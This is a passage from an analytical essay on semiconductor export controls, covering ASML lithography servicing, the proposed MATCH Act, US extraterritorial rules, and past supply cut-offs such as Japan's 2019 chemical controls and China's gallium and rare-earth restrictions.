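For now, the machines already in China may give foreign governments more immediate leverage than the machines China can't buy. Chiu counts 343 DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking. Fedasiuk and Torres write that these machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban all sales of immersion machines to China, and the Senate version would also end servicing.

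Chiu supports using this leverage, because he thinks continued servicing helps China develop its own machines. Fedasiuk and Torres add that without a servicing ban, the existing machines could run indefinitely and undermine every other restriction.

The pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years in lithography, argues in *Lithography War* (2026) that a servicing ban could help a Chinese company finally build a competitive lithography machine. The engineer thinks ASML's service contracts also protect its technology. If ASML had to leave, Chinese fabs could let Aishengna take about 350 machines apart and study the data they produce while running. ASML uses that data to improve its designs, and the fabs can't currently see it.

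That warning is plausible but probably too strong. Chinese engineers can already take apart imported DUV machines, and AI Futures Project counts this among the ways they learn. The operating data would be new to them. But a chipmaker that can't buy more scanners would want to keep the ones it has running for as long as possible, which is a good reason not to hand them over. A servicing ban could reduce China's chip output for several years and also shorten the time it needs to develop a replacement. Whether the ban would be worthwhile depends on how fast the machines would wear out, which is uncertain.

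Servicing also came up in a dispute over whether China already has an EUV machine. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML executives that the US government believed one could be operating there. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) also reports the company's argument that nobody could secretly move and run a 180-ton machine that needs constant servicing. US officials have published no evidence. ASML has an obvious interest in denying the claim, but its argument about servicing is good. Without it, a diverted machine would be more useful to take apart than to make chips with.

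### Whether controls speed up replacement

In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) accept that access to an EUV machine could help China copy individual components and understand some design choices, but they doubt that it would teach engineers how to make the whole system work reliably. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and tiny errors in temperature, vibration or alignment can ruin its output. ASML's engineers learned to control these errors through years of failures, often working with suppliers and customers. The manager responsible for EUV at TSMC, one of those customers, described the two companies as "one team".

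Nikon and Canon's failure to sell an EUV machine is good evidence for this argument, because both had decades of experience in lithography and could buy parts from the world's best suppliers. China has to develop one with weaker suppliers and under export controls.

Know-how can move with people. Sources in China's EUV project told Reuters that its prototype would have been nearly impossible without the knowledge of former ASML employees. SMIC also made progress after hiring Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and engineers who followed him. ASML can keep a machine out of China more easily than it can stop a retired engineer from moving there, but a few dozen engineers can't bring the experience of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

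Controls may speed up replacement because Chinese chipmakers avoided Chinese lithography machines when they could buy better ones. SMEE began work in 2002 and had a prototype for 90-nanometer chips in 2011, but never sold it commercially. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use domestic lithography machines in its fabs. Without customers, SMEE couldn't get the production experience it needed to improve its machines.

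Controls changed the customers' incentives. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and began supporting Chinese equipment makers. Yuliangsheng followed in 2022, SMIC was testing its immersion machine by 2025, and Aishengna started production in 2026. That is much more progress than SMEE made in the previous two decades. China had made EUV a national goal in 2015, before the Dutch ban, and would probably have spent heavily on lithography anyway. But SMIC probably wouldn't have spent its engineers' time on an inferior machine if it could have bought as many of ASML's as it wanted.

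@lithos_graphein concludes from this that the West should keep selling China some immersion machines. The engineer argues that Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's, so a Chinese newcomer would have little chance while ASML was still selling. Similarly, in Clayton and colleagues' model, a hegemon can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives and so remain dependent. The drawback for the United States is that China would make more AI chips in the meantime with the machines ASML was allowed to sell. China would also have to believe that the sales will continue, which is difficult after several rounds of tighter export controls.

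The two arguments are compatible, since controls can make China try harder without making the work easy. The balance varies by type of equipment. Before the United States restricted exports to the Chinese memory maker YMTC in 2022, American suppliers provided about half of its equipment. TrendForce reports that YMTC is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools. Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines have won many customers like YMTC within a few years, while Chinese lithography remains at about five machines a year. A ban on all chipmaking equipment may therefore end American toolmakers' leverage in etching and deposition long before it ends ASML's position in EUV.

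## The case that leverage belongs to whoever can order and withstand a cut-off

Companies don't normally turn away customers for political reasons. Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's EUV machines because governments have stopped the sales. The fourth view of leverage starts from this fact and holds that an irreplaceable firm such as ASML gives a state leverage only if the state can direct the firm and withstand the response. Farrell and Newman argued similarly in 2019 that a state needs legal authority over a network's hub, and institutions able to use that authority, to weaponize the hub.

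If leverage belongs to whoever can order and withstand a cut-off, a government may have little usable leverage even with a sole supplier on its territory, and another may have a lot without one. The United States makes no lithography machines for advanced chips, yet it has had more influence than the Netherlands over where ASML's machines go.

### What a government needs to use a chokepoint

To use a cut-off as leverage, a government needs legal authority over the supplier, allies who won't replace the lost supply, the ability to tolerate losses at home, and a credible offer to resume supply.

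A government's power to order a cut-off usually comes from export licensing. The Dutch government doesn't own ASML, but ASML needs its permission to ship an EUV machine to China. Germany has less control over Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors. EU rules let most such goods move freely between member countries, so the German government would struggle to stop Zeiss from supplying ASML.

A country needs its allies to join a cut-off when their firms make similar products. The Netherlands could withhold EUV machines on its own, but Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines, and Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in etching and deposition. If only one country stops selling these other tools, competitors elsewhere can take the orders.

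A country that orders a cut-off loses sales and may face retaliation, such as limits on rare earths. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The AI boom makes such losses easier to bear, because ASML's other customers want more EUV machines than it can build. But ASML can't simply turn the immersion machines it sells to China into EUV machines, so some of those sales would be hard to replace.

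A target also has no reason to make concessions if it expects the cut-off to continue whatever it does. When several governments can each block a sale, one government can threaten to stop sales more easily than it can offer to resume them. Suppose the Dutch and US governments can each keep an EUV machine out of China. A Chinese concession to the Netherlands would then gain nothing unless the United States also agreed to allow the sale.

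A government may cut off supply just to keep the target from making AI chips, without seeking a concession, so it need not offer to resume supply. This is denial rather than coercive leverage as defined here, although both use the same licenses. Much of the argument about ASML is clearer if one specifies which of the two a government is attempting, and against whom.

### From the EUV license to the 2023 controls

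In 2018, the Dutch government gave ASML a license to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials then campaigned for months to stop the sale. They looked for a way to block it themselves, but US law generally covered a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and the machine was below that threshold. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister, and White House officials shared an intelligence report with the Dutch. The license expired in mid-2019, and the Dutch government didn't renew it.

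In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. It also barred Americans, including those working for foreign companies, from helping those fabs without a license, and ASML told its US staff to stop serving customers in China. (A year later, the US government exempted most Americans at companies from allied countries.) Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell most of the tools they made at home, so American toolmakers risked losing orders to them.

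The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines in September. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China, but China was clearly the target.

The Dutch rules left out some older immersion machines that can still help make advanced chips. In October 2023, the United States lowered its 25% threshold to zero for those models when they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. A single controlled American part was then enough to require a US license, unless the exporting country had its own control on the machine. The Netherlands introduced one in September 2024, and ASML began applying to the Dutch government instead of the US government for those licenses. The Dutch regained authority over these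 exports, but only by adopting a control that the United States wanted.

In December 2024, the United States extended its jurisdiction to many more foreign chipmaking tools. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this the last substantive update to US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Dutch controls still covered only part of ASML's immersion business.

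The other gap is servicing. ChinaTalk points out that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research can't service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can service even machines that their governments would no longer let them sell.

### How a US rule reaches a Dutch machine

An extraterritorial rule is a law by which one state restricts sales by foreign firms, usually because their products contain or depend on its technology. For chipmaking equipment, it works as follows:

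1. The US Commerce Department specifies the equipment and the buyers it wants to keep apart.
2. It defines a link to the United States that brings foreign-made equipment under US law. The link can be an American part, or American software or technology behind the equipment's design or production.
3. A foreign manufacturer checks whether its machine has such a link. If so, it must apply for a US license, even if the machine will never enter the United States.
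4. The Commerce Department grants or refuses the license.
5. If the manufacturer ships without one, the US government can fine it, prosecute it or forbid American firms to supply it.

For American parts, the test is a percentage:

US content = 100 × (value of controlled American parts) / (value of the finished machine)

Suppose an immersion machine sells for $60 million and contains $9 million of controlled American parts. Its US content is 15%, so US law would cover it with a threshold of zero but not with one of 25%. With a zero threshold, ASML couldn't avoid US law by replacing most of the parts, because the machine would still be covered if it contained one controlled part worth $1,000.

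The United States can also control exports of parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, and the US government could allow their export only on condition that the finished machines don't go to China. This relies on ordinary authority over exports from US soil, which makes it harder to attack as overreach.

Either approach works only if losing American parts, customers or staff would hurt the foreign company more than losing the Chinese sale. US jurisdiction over ASML therefore depends partly on hard-to-replace American components in its machines.

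### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would turn this arrangement into a deadline for allies. Its main steps, as introduced on April 13, are as follows.

| Days after enactment | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with allies that make the equipment |
| 60 | List the equipment and the facilities to which the controls apply |
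| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks, including possible incentives for allies |
| 150 | Tighten controls on American equipment, and certify whether each ally has matched them |
| Up to 240 | Certify allies that needed a one-time extension |

If an ally hasn't matched the controls by its deadline, and the US government certifies that diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must extend US controls to that ally's equipment. It can do so directly, through essential components, or both. The bill sets the threshold for American content at zero. It also covers foreign products containing chips whose design or production is presumed to depend on American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, and nearly every chipmaker uses American tools, so few chipmaking machines would fall outside the controls.

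The bill's test for a chokepoint is more demanding than counting market shares. Controls apply to equipment unless China or another "country of concern" makes enough of it to meet 75% of those countries' demand, at a quality that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to use. Japan's 88% share of the market for wafer handlers wouldn't matter if China made enough good ones. The bill covers all immersion machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tool whether or not they meet this test. It mostly exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, which protects Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC.

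The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on April 2, uses the same mechanism but covers more equipment and would expire after five years.

Both versions of the bill give allies, but not China, a way to get the controls lifted. If the Netherlands adopts equivalent controls, the US government may lift its own controls on Dutch equipment, and it must restore them if the Dutch later weaken theirs. The bill is therefore a policy of denial against China and a coercive threat against the Netherlands and Japan, with a clear demand and a credible offer. The bill might even reduce American leverage over China, because a president would have less freedom to trade immersion machines for a Chinese concession.

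The bill's sponsors have dropped some restrictions since April, after objections from allies and US technology companies, but kept the countrywide ban on immersion machines, according to the Reuters report *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22. By mid-July, Senate leaders planned to add it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The White House opposed all three in August, according to Semafor.

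On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Negotiators had also softened the section on servicing, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. Under the April text, officials would have had to refuse such requests. The MATCH Act was close to passing but was not yet law, and Congress had not published the final defense package.

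### Whether to press ASML or the Dutch government

The United States could try to stop an ASML sale to China by threatening either the company or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with this example and models when each approach works better.

In the model, a dominant country sells an input to two industries in a smaller country. The first industry can't produce without it. The second also uses a rival's technology, such as Huawei network equipment, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. The dominant country wants the second industry to give up that technology and threatens to withhold its input from whoever refuses.

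The table gives two invented cases that follow the model's logic. Each industry has the same number of identical firms, and the figures are profits per firm in millions of dollars.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| First industry's profit from the dominant country's input | 5 | 30 |
| Second industry's profit from that input | 10 | 10 |
| Second industry's profit from the rival technology if all its firms use it | 25 | 25 |
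| One firm's profit from the rival technology if the others have dropped it | 8 | 15 |
| Would firms give the technology up? | Yes | No |
| Would the government give it up? | No | Yes |

In case A, a firm that expects the others to comply compares the $10 million it earns from the input with the $8 million it could earn from the rival technology alone, so it complies too. The government considers the whole country, which would lose $25 million per firm by giving up the technology but only $15 million per firm by losing the input, so it refuses. By threatening firms separately, the dominant country can therefore get compliance that their government would refuse. But it has to convince each firm that the others will comply, since a firm that expected everyone to hold out would hold out too.

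In case B, even a lone user earns more from the rival technology than from the input, so firms won't abandon the rival technology completely. But the government would also lose the first industry's $30 million if it refused, so it complies and makes the second industry bear the cost. By pressing the government, the dominant country can use its power over one industry to change what another does.

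ASML looks more like case B. In EUV, the United States can't play ASML off against competitors, as it can with many small firms. In immersion machines, competition makes it harder to pressure firms, because if Nikon left China, ASML could sell more there and would have more reason to stay. The US government can also make the Dutch government offers and threats that matter little to ASML, including over tariffs and military cooperation. This may help explain why US officials went to the Dutch government in 2019.

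In April 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, urged the secretary of state to seek curbs on ASML's sales to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The MATCH Act gives governments 150 days to act before the United States turns to their firms.

Clayton and colleagues assume that a government stays passive while a foreign power threatens its firms. They acknowledge that this assumption matters, and it fits the Dutch government poorly.

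### What would let the Netherlands or Japan refuse

The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico in November 2026 that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reported. It argues that each country should set its own export rules. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the government also objects to the economic risk. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, roughly a quarter of its 2025 total.

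The Dutch mainly dispute who should decide what ASML may sell, and don't seem to oppose controls themselves. In June, while objecting to the bill, they joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, according to Digital Pakistan.

To refuse outright, the Netherlands would need ASML to survive American retaliation. ASML could remove some American parts from its immersion machines, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes competing light sources, but it has no alternative to Cymer for EUV. Replacing the light source also wouldn't be enough to avoid the MATCH Act, which covers machines that contain chips made with American tools.

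European law offers some protection. The EU's blocking statute lets it forbid companies to obey particular foreign laws. The EU did this when the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they couldn't risk losing the American market. The newer anti-coercion instrument lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs and other restrictions, but the Dutch can't use it alone because it requires the support of a large majority of member states. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, similarly argues that the division of powers between Brussels and national governments makes it hard for the EU to build up and use chokepoints.

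The Netherlands has a far stronger threat in theory. TSMC uses ASML's EUV machines to make Nvidia's accelerators, and Intel and Micron buy the machines too. The Dutch government could eventually halt the American AI boom by stopping ASML from selling and servicing them. Japan could do damage sooner by withholding photoresist. Both threats would look formidable under Clayton and colleagues' measure of power, which counts the target's loss.

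Neither the Netherlands nor Japan could easily carry out a threat to cut off chipmaking equipment. ASML would lose its best customers and probably its access to American parts, while Taiwan and South Korea would suffer from a dispute they didn't start. Both the Netherlands and Japan also rely on the United States for defense. A smaller threat, such as delaying a few deliveries to American fabs, would be more credible, but it would invite retaliation for a modest gain.

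The two countries would have a better chance of resisting together. If only the Netherlands gave in, Nikon could sell more immersion machines to China, so a joint refusal would remove one of the Dutch government's worries about holding out. It would also make the United States choose between dropping the demand and punishing two allies whose products it needs. Even then, the US government could start by restricting components, and Dutch and Japanese firms might comply before their governments agreed on a response.

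The Dutch are more likely to repeat what they did in 2024 and adopt their own version of the US control. The US Senate bill would allow this because it accepts policies with "the same practical effect". The Netherlands would keep the licensing office and some discretion, but ASML would still lose most of the sales. TrendForce reports that Dutch officials have lobbied heavily against the bill in Washington, with limited prospects of success.

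This record supports the fourth view over a simple bottleneck account, in which a Dutch monopoly should give the Netherlands the decisive say. But American influence over ASML also depends on other US strengths, including light sources, chipmaking tools, a large market and military alliances. Some of these come with a large chip industry, so the record also partly supports the value-share view.

### Whether using chokepoints makes everyone less secure

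Farrell now thinks that governments have learned the lesson of weaponized interdependence too well. In October 2026, he described a "chokepoint view", shared by the Trump and Biden administrations and Xi Jinping, in which each power tries to hold as many chokepoints as it can and deny them to its adversaries. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan argue in *Foreign Affairs* that officials focus on what they could withhold and neglect what happens when many countries prepare to do the same at once.

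Their argument extends the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbors feel threatened and arm too, and all end up less safe. In the economic version, a country that fears a cut-off looks for supplies of its own and for something it could withhold in return. Its trading partners then have more to fear and do the same. Each step may be sensible alone, but together they make supply chains more expensive and less reliable. Farrell cites the MATCH Act as a possible example, because China could respond to the loss of immersion machines by denying ASML rare-earth metals.

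Beijing has already denounced the bill and the two chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Allies are reacting too. Farrell mentions a scenario by European researchers in which the Pentagon comes to treat the loss of control over ASML's machines like nuclear proliferation, and the US government tries to take joint control of the company. The scenario is speculative, but a European government that takes it seriously has a reason to want fewer American parts in ASML's machines, which would eventually weaken the US rules.

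Supporters of tighter controls worry more about what China will do with the equipment. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, want the United States to rally its partners because they consider the machines critical to China's military ambitions. The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that those adversaries can't build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Chiu wants to use foreign servicing as leverage and thinks existing US rules already allow it.

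There is also a commercial motive. American toolmakers already face tougher restrictions than ASML and Tokyo Electron, and the sponsors present the bill as a way to make the restrictions more equal. The security argument may still be right, but the United States would be asking allies to bear most of the new losses, partly to benefit their American competitors.

Threats meant to win concessions become less effective as the target finds replacements, so Farrell's criticism applies more to them than to cut-offs meant to deny the target a technology. If a few more years without good lithography machines would keep China from making millions of AI chips, supporters of a cut-off could accept that China will trust foreign suppliers less. China also wanted its own EUV machines before the Dutch license lapsed, so restraint might not have preserved much trust.

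The supporters' case still depends on the delay being worth more than the retaliation and on allies continuing to cooperate. The Dutch government would have less reason to help watch for diversion or share what it learns about Chinese buyers if it restricted ASML under pressure from a 150-day deadline than if it chose to do so. The Senate version itself calls a diplomatic agreement the "most sustainable path" to common controls.

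## What happened when supplies were cut off

The Dutch, facing a 150-day deadline, and Chinese fabs, facing a servicing ban, both have to guess how much a cut-off would hurt, but they have some past cases to learn from. Since 2019, governments have restricted several inputs that chipmakers or their customers need, and the war in Ukraine interrupted the supply of another. The table compares six cases. The trade values are rough, and the stock figures are rougher because companies rarely publish what they hold.

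| Supply and buyer | Yearly trade | Supplier's share | Buyers' stocks | Did production stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese chemicals to South Korea, 2019 | $400 million | 70% to 90% of world output | Up to three months | No |
| Chinese gallium to the United States, from 2023 | $4 million to $15 million (all US imports) | 99% of primary output | About two months | No known stoppage |
| Chinese rare earths to the world, 2025 | About $3 billion, as magnets | Over 90% of refining | Weeks to months | Some car plants, from May 2025 |
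| American EDA software to China, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Over 70% of China's market | Software already installed | No |
| Nexperia chips packaged in China, 2025 | About $1.4 billion | About 40% of basic car chips | A few weeks | Some car plants, from October 2025 |
| Ukrainian neon to the world, 2022 | Tens of millions of dollars | About half of chip-grade output | Weeks to months | No |

Market share is a poor guide to how much the cutoffs disrupted buyers. China produces nearly all primary gallium, but American users seem to have kept operating without buying it directly from China. Nexperia's customers had to stop building cars, even though Nexperia had strong competitors.

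### Japan's chemicals and South Korea

In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered two Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan insists that a 1965 treaty settled such claims. On July 1, 2019, it announced that exporters would need a separate license for every shipment to South Korea of three materials: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, while the polyimide goes mostly into flexible displays. Japan said it was worried about South Korea's own export controls. The Korean government still describes the move as retaliation for the court rulings, for example in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023).

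Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019) calculated in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* that Korean firms stood to lose about 250 times as much in sales as Japanese ones if supplies stopped completely. Each month, South Korea was importing $33.6 million of the materials from Japan and exporting $8.4 billion of chips and display parts that depended on them. Stockpiles wouldn't have helped for long, because photoresist keeps for only three to six months and Samsung reportedly asked its suppliers to hold just three months' worth of chemicals.

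Production didn't stop, largely because Japan kept approving most of the trade. It granted the first photoresist licenses in August 2019 and allowed three-year bulk licenses for some photoresist that December. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of them to other countries and with its other chemical exports. It found that hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019, but photoresist and polyimide exports barely changed.

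The photoresist result is of limited use because a temporary fall in trade of the restricted type could easily go unnoticed in the customs data. Japan restricted mainly EUV resist, which was less than 1% by weight of the customs category that Makioka and Zhang had to use. It might have been as much as a quarter of the category's trade by value, since it costs roughly $4,000 a kilogram and the category average is $150.

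Hydrogen fluoride is therefore the only one of the three that provides much evidence about a real cut-off. Japan made about 70% of the world's supply, and nearly all of its sales to South Korea disappeared for a quarter. Yet South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because firms bought more from Taiwan and the United States. Korean suppliers also expanded. The short-run model, which assumes other suppliers can't increase their deliveries, would have predicted a much worse outcome.

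Samsung found a different way around the restriction on EUV resist. It began buying from a Belgian plant that the Japanese company JSR ran with imec, a Belgian research institute. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in the first quarter of the controls, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, as one would expect if Samsung was buying the expensive EUV type. Japan's licensing rules covered exports from Japan, so a Japanese-owned plant elsewhere could keep selling. A count of Japanese firms' market share would have missed this limit on the government's power. (The loophole may be smaller now, since a state-backed Japanese fund owns JSR.)

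### How far Korea had replaced them

The controls lasted 44 months, long enough to compare how quickly Korean firms replaced each material. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* gives Japan's share of South Korean imports when the controls began and near their end.

| Material | Share from Japan, 2019 (%) | Share from Japan, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
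| Photoresist | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2 | 7.7 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9 | 33.3 |

The categories are broad, especially for polyimide. *Korea reliant on Japan's key industrial components* (Nam, 2020) reported that Japan still provided over 90% of imports of fluorinated polyimide a year into the dispute, although many Korean companies had begun using local products. Import shares also leave out Korean production, so they understate the progress in hydrogen fluoride, where the Korean firms Solbrain and SK Materials had started mass-producing very pure grades by 2020.

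Most of the change in hydrogen fluoride came in the first year. Photoresist was much harder to replace. Kim, Park and Moon, in *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization... Dependence Remains High*, found that imports of Japanese photoresist rose by a third in early 2020, when imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride were down 86%. A Korean company, Dongjin Semichem, did not mass-produce a replacement until the end of 2022. According to SemiMedia (2025), Japan's photoresist share was still 65.4% in 2024, a year after it lifted the controls.

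This supports the replacement view over the bottleneck view. Japan had a dominant share of both chemicals, but it lost most of its leverage from one within a year. Its leverage from the other probably survived the dispute, partly because Japan never used it fully.

Replacing the Japanese supplies was expensive. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the Korean government had to invest over 7 trillion won, or around $6 billion, in materials, parts and equipment. That was about 15 times what South Korea had been paying Japan each year for the three chemicals, though the money covered far more than those. A Korean trade professor told Asia Economy that companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for what used to cost 100.

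The dispute also hurt Japan. The hydrogen fluoride maker Stella Chemifa's quarterly sales fell by 21% and its operating profit by 88%, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods unrelated to chips. ITIF's *Understanding the South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute and Its Impacts* (2020) reports that Japan's share of South Korea's beer imports fell from 16% to 1.5%. South Korea also complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an agreement on sharing military intelligence, which it kept only after American pressure.

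Japan eventually got something close to what it wanted. On March 6, 2023, South Korea announced that a Korean foundation funded by companies would compensate the forced laborers. Within hours the two governments announced trade talks, and later that month Japan eased the controls and South Korea dropped its complaint. The chemicals are unlikely to have been the deciding factor, because by then they were a much smaller problem for South Korea than in 2019. The president who made this apparent concession, Yoon Suk Yeol, had also replaced the one Japan originally pressed. A Japanese official quoted in Kitco's *South Korea companies to pay to resolve forced labour dispute with Japan* (2023) thought the threat from North Korea was a main cause, and the United States had been urging both sides to reconcile.

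### Gallium and germanium

China has tried a longer restriction on a more concentrated supply. In August 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium. It approved most applications at first, but on December 3, 2024, a day after new American chip controls, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. China refines nearly 60% of the world's germanium, a smaller share than it has of gallium, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. The same article cites a US Geological Survey (USGS) estimate that losing both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in semiconductors.

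The latest gallium figures from USGS (2026) don't suggest losses on that scale. American users consumed 17,800 kilograms in 2023, 18,700 in 2024 and an estimated 19,000 in 2025, when the ban was in force until November. Their stocks stayed at about 3,400 kilograms, or nine weeks' use, so they didn't maintain consumption by running them down. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms.

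Hart and Funaiole calculate in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China's share of US raw gallium imports fell from about 38% in 2022 to less than 5% in 2025. Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia replaced China as suppliers. None of them makes primary gallium, but all have plants that recover it from semiconductor waste. Some Chinese suppliers also reportedly mislabeled gallium and sent it through third countries, which is easy to do because buyers need only small amounts.

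The main effect was on price. Gallium reached a record $1,850 a kilogram outside China in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025. At that price, a year's American consumption would cost about $35 million. The increase hurts the firms that buy gallium, but it is tiny compared with the value of the radar systems and radio chips that contain it. This is what the cost-share rule predicts for a cheap input as long as buyers can still get some.

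There are also signs of a real shortage. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American gallium supplier, said a lack of scrap was holding back its growth. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, had not received a single permit to sell them to American customers. Recycled gallium also came from China, so the scrap may eventually run short if China keeps its exports to all countries low. New gallium plants outside China are due to reach full production in mid-2027 at the earliest.

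China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and the White House said this amounted to removing the controls. But Hart and Funaiole found that exports hadn't meaningfully resumed by the spring of 2026. They suggest that officials may be overwhelmed with applications, worried about military uses, trying to favor Chinese chipmakers or keeping something to bargain with. Outsiders would find any of these explanations hard to disprove, which makes licensing convenient for a government that wants to restrict supply without announcing it.

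The suspension now runs until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters still need licenses, and China still bans sales to American military users.

It is hard to name anything the United States gave up because of the gallium ban. The December 2024 chip controls that prompted it are still in force. This counts against the bottleneck view, since the gallium market has an HHI close to the maximum. The case is weaker evidence about AI accelerators, whose processors and memory are made of silicon, but it does show that a near-monopoly over a raw material can raise its price without shutting down the factories that use it.

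### Rare earths against design software

Rare earths gave China far more leverage, even though its share of the market was no larger. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. The seven elements include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Car motors, wind turbines, missiles and some machines in chip factories use such magnets.

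Chinese officials were slow to approve licenses, and by May exports of rare-earth magnets were down about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago SUV plant for a week that month, and Suzuki paused production of its Swift in Japan. Several European parts makers also closed production lines. A magnet is a small part of the cost of a car, but carmakers couldn't redesign a motor in the few weeks their stocks lasted. Some flew parts in at great expense or considered sending motors to China to have the magnets installed.

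The United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip design (EDA) software. In late May, the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licenses to sell it to China. The three companies had more than 70% of the Chinese market, and Synopsys and Cadence together earned about $1.5 billion a year there. Synopsys stopped taking Chinese orders and withdrew its financial forecast. The department restricted other exports at about the same time, including ethane and aircraft engine parts.

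Nobody reported that a Chinese chip factory or design project had stopped. Installed software generally keeps working until its license runs out, although customers lose support and updates. Designing a chip also takes years, so a halt would take a long time to affect production. On July 2, less than six weeks after the first letters, the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions. In return, China was to speed up approvals for rare earths.

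The EDA halt is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a long cut-off would do. It worked to some extent as a bargaining move, because the United States got more magnets in return for lifting a restriction it had only just imposed. But China had done the same thing with the magnets, on a larger scale. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the magnet deal also included permission for Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, the weaker chip it had made for China. Nvidia had lobbied hard for that permission, so the magnets may not have been decisive. If they were, China used an input from outside the semiconductor industry to loosen a control on AI chips.

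On October 9, 2025, China announced licensing for five more rare-earth elements and claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. License applications related to making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, which include every current AI accelerator, would have needed individual review. The rules closely resembled American extraterritorial controls. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff and new restrictions on software.

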